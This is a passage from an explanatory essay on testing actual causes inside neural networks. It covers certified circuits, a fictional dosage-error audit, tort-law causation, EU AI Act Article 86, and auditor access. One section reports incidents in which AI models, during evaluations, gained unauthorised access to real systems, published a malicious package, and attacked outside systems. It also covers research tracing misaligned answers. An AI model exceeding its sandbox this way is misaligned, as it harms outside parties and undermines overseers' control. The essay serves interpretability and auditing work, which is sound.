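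Freezing still matters in this version. Suppose Alice's bank checks the credit of a random 20 percent of women, but rejected Alice without checking hers. Pearl's probability of necessity and sufficiency, a standard measure that freezes nothing, is 0.18 for her credit and 0.045 for her gender, so it wrongly ranks her credit first. PCI ranks her gender first because some of its draws freeze the fact that she did not fail a credit check.

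Urbaniak and colleagues tested PCI on a small artificial model that included preemption, overdetermination, ordinary causes and irrelevant variables, and it matched the exact verdicts in all ten comparisons. They then added variables, with a time limit of 60 minutes. Exact enumeration timed out at 17 variables, while PCI reached between 73 and 145, depending on the test. At 89 variables, PCI identified causes correctly 85 percent of the time.

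They also prove that, under certain conditions, a variable's exact score is positive if and only if it is an actual cause. A finite sample can still miss a cause if few contingencies reveal it. For example, suppose a head's effect appears only when ten particular backups are all frozen. If each draw freezes each component independently with probability ½, about one draw in a thousand freezes all ten. With 20 backups, it is about one in a million. A low score may therefore mean either that the component hardly matters or that the draws rarely froze the right backups.

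PCI needs a causal model that can simulate what would have happened if something had been different. A language model already provides one, because researchers can rerun it with any component changed. However, Urbaniak and colleagues tested PCI on artificial examples, an epidemic model, and a deployed property-valuation model, not on the internal components of a language model.

### Circuits with guarantees

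Hadad and colleagues do search for internal components, but they look for circuits that are sufficient for an output, not the components that actually caused it. They guarantee two kinds of robustness. An input-robust circuit's output stays within a chosen distance of the full network's output for every input in a small continuous region, such as all slightly altered versions of an image. A patching-robust circuit's output stays within that distance when the components outside the circuit are set to the values they take on any input in the region.

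No finite number of tests can establish either property, because the regions contain infinitely many points. Hadad and colleagues join the circuit and the full network into one larger network and pass it to a verifier, a program that calculates guaranteed bounds on a network's output. The circuit is certified if the bounds show that its output can never differ from the full network's by more than the chosen distance.

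Hadad and colleagues tested this on small image classifiers for handwritten digits, everyday objects, traffic signs and aircraft taxiing. The components were neurons in the digit classifier and convolutional filters, which detect small patterns in an image, in the others. Circuits found by testing sample inputs were input-robust in only 9.5 to 46.5 percent of cases. The certified circuits were always robust and only slightly larger. Certifying patching robustness took from about three minutes to an hour and a half per circuit, compared with less than a second for ordinary methods. They acknowledge that verifiers can't yet handle state-of-the-art models.

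They also distinguish four degrees of minimality:

| Type of minimal circuit | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one of its components makes it unfaithful |
| Locally minimal | Removing any one component makes it unfaithful |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components makes it unfaithful |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit anywhere in the network has fewer components |

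AC3 corresponds to subset-minimality, because it requires that no smaller part of the cause satisfy AC2. Local minimality is too weak. In the toy network that checks whether an odd number of components are 1, removing any one of three components can make a circuit unfaithful, even though removing two whose effects cancel leaves it faithful. Cardinal minimality is stricter than AC3, which allows causes of different sizes, such as a single component and a separate pair that are both actual causes of the same output.

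Even so, proving that a circuit is minimal does not prove that it is a cause, because the circuit is minimal for preserving the output, whereas a cause is minimal for removing it.

Certified robustness makes subset-minimal circuits easier to find. If a circuit works whatever values the outside components take, it also works when one of them takes its true value, so adding components can't break it. This gives the monotonicity that earlier examples assumed. The proof requires that the patching region include the input region and allow every mixture of activations from different inputs in it. Under these conditions, trying to remove each component once is enough to find a subset-minimal circuit.

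Finding a cardinally minimal circuit takes longer. Hadad and colleagues searched for small sets of components whose removal breaks every circuit, then calculated the smallest group of components that includes at least one from each set. They stopped at sets of three. Llama-3.2-1B has about 10¹⁶ sets of three edges, so even this limited search is infeasible there.

### What is feasible inside a language model

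An exhaustive search is practical for a small group of components chosen in advance. At a thousand forward passes per second, testing every role assignment for 15 heads would take about four hours. The result is exact for a causal model in which those heads are the only variables, but freezing a component outside the group could reveal further causes. The result also depends on how the analyst chose the group. Scores based on gradients or single ablations can overlook redundant components and dormant backups, which are the cases that require the search.

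The order of the layers makes some questions about a whole model easier, because freezing a component matters only if it comes after the suspected cause and can respond to the change. If the suspected cause is the output of a head in the second-to-last layer of GPT-2 small, at the last token of the prompt, only 14 components can respond: that layer's MLP, the 12 heads in the last layer and the last MLP. They allow 2¹⁴ = 16,384 contingencies, which would take 16 seconds to test. For a head one layer earlier, there are 27 components and 134 million contingencies, which would take about 37 hours. For heads in still earlier layers, or if the variables are individual edges, the full test soon becomes impractical.

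For whole networks, only approximate searches are feasible, such as scoring edges by their gradients or sampling contingencies. These searches can find candidate causes, and a single rerun can confirm one. If corrupting a component while freezing a particular set of others makes the output disappear, that component is an actual cause. If several components were corrupted together, the same result shows that some group among them is a cause. Showing that a component is not a cause is much harder, because it requires ruling out every contingency, and an approximate search of a large network tries almost none of them.

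## What can a circuit prove about one harmful output in an audit?

When an AI system gives a harmful answer, an auditor may have several questions about a component in its circuit. Would the model have given the same answer without it? Did it help produce the answer? How much did it contribute? Will removing it keep this from happening again? Who is accountable? These questions require different tests, and a component can pass one and fail another.

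### A fictional case: the dangerous dose

Suppose a nurse asks a medical assistant built on a language model for a child's dose of a drug. The prompt includes a reference sheet that lists 50 mg for adults and 5 mg for children, and the assistant answers "50". The margin, the logit of "50" minus the logit of "5", is 4.0, so the dangerous dose is about 55 times as probable as the safe one.

The auditor's corrupted prompt is the same text with the adult dose blanked out. A query circuit for the answer includes attention head A, which copies the number from the adult line. The auditor also tests a later head, B. To remove a head, the auditor replaces its output with its output on the corrupted prompt.

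| Intervention | Margin | Preferred dose |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 50 mg |
| A removed | 3.6 | 50 mg |
| B removed | 3.9 | 50 mg |
| A removed, B frozen at its original output | −0.3 | 5 mg |
| A and B both removed | −0.4 | 5 mg |

A simple account fits all five margins. In the original run, A adds 4.3, B adds 0.1 and the rest of the network subtracts 0.4. When the auditor removes A, B's contribution rises to 4.0, so the margin is 4.0 − 0.4 = 3.6. On this account, B is a dormant backup and this is a case of preemption.

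Faithfulness scores would not reveal this. If the margin on the corrupted prompt is −1.0, a circuit that leaves out only B has a margin of 3.9 and an NDF of 1 − 0.1/5 = 0.98, while one that leaves out only A has a margin of 3.6 and an NDF of 0.92. Two auditors could each report a highly faithful circuit and blame different heads.

### Would the assistant have given the dose without A?

The auditor removes A from the full network, reruns the original prompt and lets the rest of the network recompute. The margin is then 3.6, so the assistant would still have answered "50" without A.

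That is the right answer to this question, but it is easy to overinterpret. An auditor who stopped after the two single ablations would rule out both heads, since neither ablation changes the answer and each lowers the margin by a tenth or less. Removing both heads together shows that this is wrong. Overdetermination can mislead an auditor in the same way.

### Did A help produce it?

Here the auditor needs the run that removes A with B frozen. The margin in that run is −0.3, so A satisfies AC2 with B as the contingency. A also satisfies AC3 because it is a single component, so it is an actual cause of the model's preference for "50". B is not an actual cause, because removing it leaves the margin at 3.9 whether or not A is frozen, and any larger set that includes A is not minimal. These conclusions assume a causal model in which A and B are the only variables. Freezing other components might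 reveal more causes.

The joint ablation alone is not enough to reach this verdict. If the margin had stayed at 3.6 with B frozen, that would have meant B was fully active from the start, and the cause would have been A and B together, as in the forest with two fires. The margins without freezing (3.6, 3.9 and −0.4) would still have been the same.

An audit should keep looking for causes after it finds A. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* recommends that audits search for all minimal causes.

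### How large was A's share?

Removing A lowers the margin by 0.4. Removing A with B frozen lowers it by 4.3, which is more than the whole margin. Either number could be A's share. The effects of removing A and B separately add up to only 0.5, but removing both together lowers the margin by 4.4.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result, averages a component's effect over every order in which one could remove the components. Removing A first lowers the margin by 0.4, and removing it after B lowers it by 4.3, so

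A's share = (0.4 + 4.3)/2 = 2.35

B's share = (0.1 + 4.0)/2 = 2.05.

These shares add up to 4.4, but B receives almost half of the total even though it contributed only 0.1 in the original run. The Shapley value would also be the same if the answer had been overdetermined, because the calculation doesn't use the frozen run. Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility is no substitute, because it ignores the size of the effects. Reporting both 0.4 and 4.3, and saying what each measures, is more informative than giving a single percentage.

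### Will removing A prevent a recurrence?

A repair aimed only at A would fail on the prompt that led to the audit, because with a margin of 3.6 the dangerous dose is still about 37 times as probable as the safe one. The repair must also address B, even though B was not a cause of the original answer.

Even removing both heads may not prevent the dangerous answer. A margin of −0.4 makes "5" only about 1.5 times as probable as "50". If the assistant samples between these two doses, it will still give the dangerous one about 40 percent of the time.

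To test whether the error recurs, the auditor has to apply the repair and run the assistant many times on new prompts of the same kind, with other drugs and layouts. A third head may copy the adult dose on some of them. The auditor also has to check ordinary requests, because a head that copies the adult dose is useful when the patient is an adult. The best repair might be to change the sheet instead of the network. If the assistant answers correctly when the sheet has no adult line, the hospital could use separate sheets for children.

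### Who is answerable?

Ablation can't show who is liable for a harmful output, because the law assigns liability to people and organisations, and ablation changes only parts of the model. The relevant test is whether the output would still have occurred if one of them had acted differently. For example, an auditor could rerun the prompt with the sheet the hospital should have used, or compare the model with a version trained without the data that a developer should have excluded.

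Tort law, which deals with compensation for harm, normally starts with the but-for test. A plaintiff has to prove more than causation, such as the defendant's negligence. Courts have long made exceptions to the but-for test when each of several causes was enough to produce the harm. In a 1920 Minnesota case, Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway, a fire from a railway engine merged with another fire and burned the plaintiff's property. Under a strict but-for test, the railway could have escaped liability by showing that the other fire would have done the same damage. The court instead allowed the jury to hold the railway liable if its fire was a material or substantial element in causing the damage.

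This became known as the substantial factor test. The American Law Institute adopted it in its first two Restatements of Torts, which are influential summaries of American law. The test's weakness is that "substantial" has no clear meaning. If courts applied it to the dosage case, A would look trivial with an effect of 0.4 and decisive with an effect of 4.3.

The third Restatement dropped the phrase "substantial factor." It uses the but-for test and adds a rule for multiple sufficient causes, under which each act counts as a cause if it would have been a but-for cause without the others. The NESS test reaches the same result in such cases. Some American courts still use the substantial factor test.

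The verdict is different in cases of preemption. In the poisoned tea case, the law would treat only Sharon, who fired the shot, as the cause of Victoria's death. By analogy, A rather than B caused the dose.

However, this distinction may not matter in court. If one company trained the whole model, it is responsible for both heads, and it can't defend itself by pointing out that B would have given the same dose. The distinction would matter more if one company had trained the original model and another had created B by training that model further. The first company could then argue that its part made no difference, as the railway might have done. To assess that argument, an auditor would need both versions of the model, because a circuit from the final version doesn't show where each head's behaviour came from.

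### What Article 86 requires

The European Union's AI Act gives some people a right to an explanation. According to the current text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the right applies when a deployer (an organisation that uses an AI system) makes a decision about someone based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, except those in the annex's second category. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then give them "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the decision's main elements.

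Explaining a decision under Article 86 of the EU AI Act doesn't require a circuit. The system's role depends partly on what staff did with its output, which experiments on the network can't show. To explain the main elements of the decision, it is more useful to identify the input features that caused it than the attention heads. An applicant can check and dispute the claim "The bank rejected you because of your recorded income," for example. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer group BEUC, argues that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. A circuit might help an auditor verify the bank's explanation, but changing the recorded income and rerunning the system would test it more directly.

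The right also probably wouldn't cover the medical assistant, because it applies only to high-risk systems listed in Annex III, and medical devices count as high-risk under Annex I, which covers regulated products. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, published an opinion piece arguing that the right "lingers in the shadow" of its equivalent in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

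Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, an unofficial copy of the law, gives 2 August 2026 as the general starting date and does not list Article 86 as an exception. But under the amending act from the Council of the EU (2026), the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk do not start until 2 December 2027, so it is unclear how much anyone can use the Article 86 right before then.

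The Act comes closer to requiring circuits in its rules on documentation. Companies have to document the system's general logic and assess the technical measures needed to help people interpret its outputs. But Mahale found that such statements are unstable, including a version for people affected by a decision. That version had only two possible wordings, yet the wording differed in 39.5 percent of pairs of specifications.

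### Published investigations of harmful outputs

Developers have begun to publish investigations of particular harmful outputs. In 2026, Anthropic examined four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. In the most serious, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed. The model's written reasoning repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation, and Anthropic wanted to know whether this belief explained the model's actions.

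The researchers edited the transcript at chosen points and had the model continue from there. At one of these points, adding evidence that the systems were real increased how often the model acknowledged that they might be real, from about 11 to 88 percent of runs. But the model went on to act outside its sandbox in about 45 percent of runs either way, which suggests that its stated belief was not a but-for cause of those actions. When a single line stated outright that the host was on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by the original route, though in 22 percent of runs it looked for a simulated way to upload it. Both edits targeted the same belief, so the verdict on whether that belief mattered depended on which edit was made, just as results in activation patching depend on the replacement activation.

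Anthropic also looked for signs of unstated doubt in the model's activations. One tool measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word. In sentences that called the environment simulated, words such as "probably" and "perhaps" registered at 11.6 percent of positions, compared with 8.2 percent in a matched control. A second tool describes activations in ordinary language. Its descriptions indicated that the environment was real in 44 of the 234 actions where the model's reasoning called it simulated. Anthropic considers these results "inconclusive on their own", partly because the second tool can produce false descriptions. Even if the readings are right, they show only that the information was present, not that the model's actions depended on it. A search through the training data found no single root cause.

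In another incident, an internal research model attacked outside systems and then stopped when it recognised a real company. When the researchers replayed the transcript from that point, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 percent of runs. An explanation of why it stopped in the original run may therefore describe a rare event, although the model might have stopped later in other runs.

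Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, traced misaligned answers from an OpenAI model to internal features and then tested the features by intervention. They collected pairs of answers to the same prompts, one acceptable and one not. For each answer, they estimated a feature's contribution as

−(g · d)((a − ā) · d),

where g is the gradient of the model's loss on that answer, d is the feature's direction, a is the activation and ā is the average activation. The loss is lower when the answer is more probable, so a positive score means that the feature made the answer more probable than it would have been at average strength. They subtracted the acceptable answer's score from the other's and averaged the differences over all the pairs.

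Suppressing many of the 100 highest-scoring features made misaligned answers less common, and the effects were larger than random features typically have. This is good evidence that the features affect this kind of answer, but weaker evidence about any one answer, because the scores were averages over 35 pairs in one experiment and 148 in another. The formula also relies on a single gradient, so, like plain EAP, it can miss redundant causes.

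Reading activations without intervening seems to add little to such investigations. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents a transcript and asked them to predict whether a given edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. Agents that could also use one of three tools for reading the model's activations did no better than agents that saw only the transcript. The tools' output often included descriptions of both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never a claim that one caused the other. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that causal claims based on such tools are only suggestive. They did not test circuits, and most of the behaviours were simpler than those in the Anthropic incidents.

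### What an audit record should contain

The dosage investigation needs a fairly detailed record so that another auditor can repeat it and either reach the same verdict or find out exactly why not.

| Entry | What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| The original run | Exact model weights, full prompt, software, sampling settings and random seed | A small difference can change the answer |
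| The effect | The token explained, the alternative token and the threshold | A is the only cause of "50 outscores 5", but B is also a cause of "the margin is above 3.95" |
| Replacement values | The corrupted prompts and the activations taken from them | They define what "removed" means |
| Sufficiency test | The circuit's own margin as well as its NDF | The NDF doesn't show whether the answer survived |
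| Removal test | The full network's margin without the circuit, and without each main component | A faithful circuit may be dispensable |
| Joint and frozen ablations | Every group removed and every component frozen, including tests that changed nothing | Single ablations miss backups and redundant causes |
| Controls | Results for random components and for activations from similar prompts | Any large disturbance may change the answer |
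| Other settings | Circuits and verdicts under other defensible choices, including failed searches | The result may depend on an arbitrary choice |

Long answers need one more entry, the reason for choosing this token and not an earlier one that made the dangerous dose likely.

Random and content controls rule out different mistakes. For a random control, the auditor could replace other heads that are in the same layers as A and B and have outputs of similar size. If this also changes the answer, A and B may not be special. For a content control, the auditor could take A's output from a sheet with an adult dose of 40 mg and freeze B as before. If "40" becomes more likely, A carries the number itself. If the margin hardly changes, A probably supplies a general signal that the model needs for any such question.

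The frozen margin of −0.3 is close to zero, so it also needs checking with other corrupted prompts. If a slightly different prompt gave a margin of 0.2, A would no longer count as a cause of the preference under that contingency, though it would still have a large effect on the margin.

Failed searches belong in the record because leaving them out can make a method look more reliable than it is. In Mahale's study, the share of specifications that returned no circuit ranged from 0.3 to 77.9 percent, depending on the metric. Mahale's protocol requires companies to report these failure rates.

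Negative results also need careful wording, because an auditor usually can't prove that B was not a cause. Others can check the narrower claim that B was not a cause under a listed set of contingencies.

### Who has the necessary access

An auditor can edit prompts and resample answers through a chat window or an ordinary API. Freezing B requires more access, because the auditor has to read the model's activations and write new ones into the forward pass.

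Anyone with suitable hardware can do this if the weights are public. As of November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025) listed Meta, DeepSeek and Z.ai as having released frontier model weights. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Alibaba had released weights only for less advanced models. Outside auditors therefore need the developer's permission for most of the leading closed models.

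Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the final version of a model shortly before its release, as Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) notes. Access improved somewhat in late 2026. Anthropic agreed to let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigate the four incidents for an initial eight weeks. METR can see transcripts from outside the incident period, and Anthropic employees may share confidential information with it.

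In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that staff from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would work inside the company. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people from Apollo will spend four months there studying whether models try to subvert efforts to align or control them, and they may publish the limits of their access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations. Neither project mainly traces the causes of particular outputs. OpenAI's chief executive had promised "employee level" access, but many researchers told NPR that the programme fell far short of this.

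The amending act allows the EU's AI Office to order companies to explain their AI systems and provide access to them. The office can also appoint outside experts and auditors. These powers cover systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and systems in very large online platforms and search engines. They exclude systems related to products covered by Annex I. The medical assistant is probably one of these, so a national authority would have to investigate that case. The provision doesn't specify whether "access" includes weights and activations.

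Article 86 makes hospitals and other deployers responsible for explaining decisions, but they are often the least able to do so because many use a model through an interface that shows them only its text.

### Circuits as a source of hypotheses

Despite these limits, an auditor with full access has good reason to start from a circuit. The tests in the dosage case were simple once the auditor suspected heads A and B, but someone had to find those two heads first. Even GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which form 10,296 pairs. If a circuit narrows the search to 20 heads, only 190 pairs are left.

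The first circuit may well omit B, but it can still help the auditor find B. The auditor can remove A and run the search again. B now adds 4.0 to the margin, so it is much easier to detect. This is the idea behind conditional co-ablation. The auditor can repeat these steps until removing all the components found so far changes the answer.

Some questions can be answered more quickly by editing the prompt than by finding a circuit. Blanking out the adult dose, for example, would show whether the number came from that line. A circuit is useful when the auditor wants to know how the number reached the answer, for instance to repair the model or to monitor the same route in future. Wu and Barez also want such circuits to help check that a medical system's advice doesn't depend on irrelevant features. Developers already use similar methods alongside others. Anthropic, for example, experimented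 with using attribution graphs to investigate Claude Opus 4.6 before its release.

The main argument for using circuits this way is that a hypothesis can be right even if an unreliable method suggested it. The search that found A may have been noisy, and another seed might have missed A. But the frozen rerun with a margin of −0.3 doesn't depend on that search. Anyone with the same weights, prompt and replacement values can repeat the rerun, including an auditor whose own circuit left A out.
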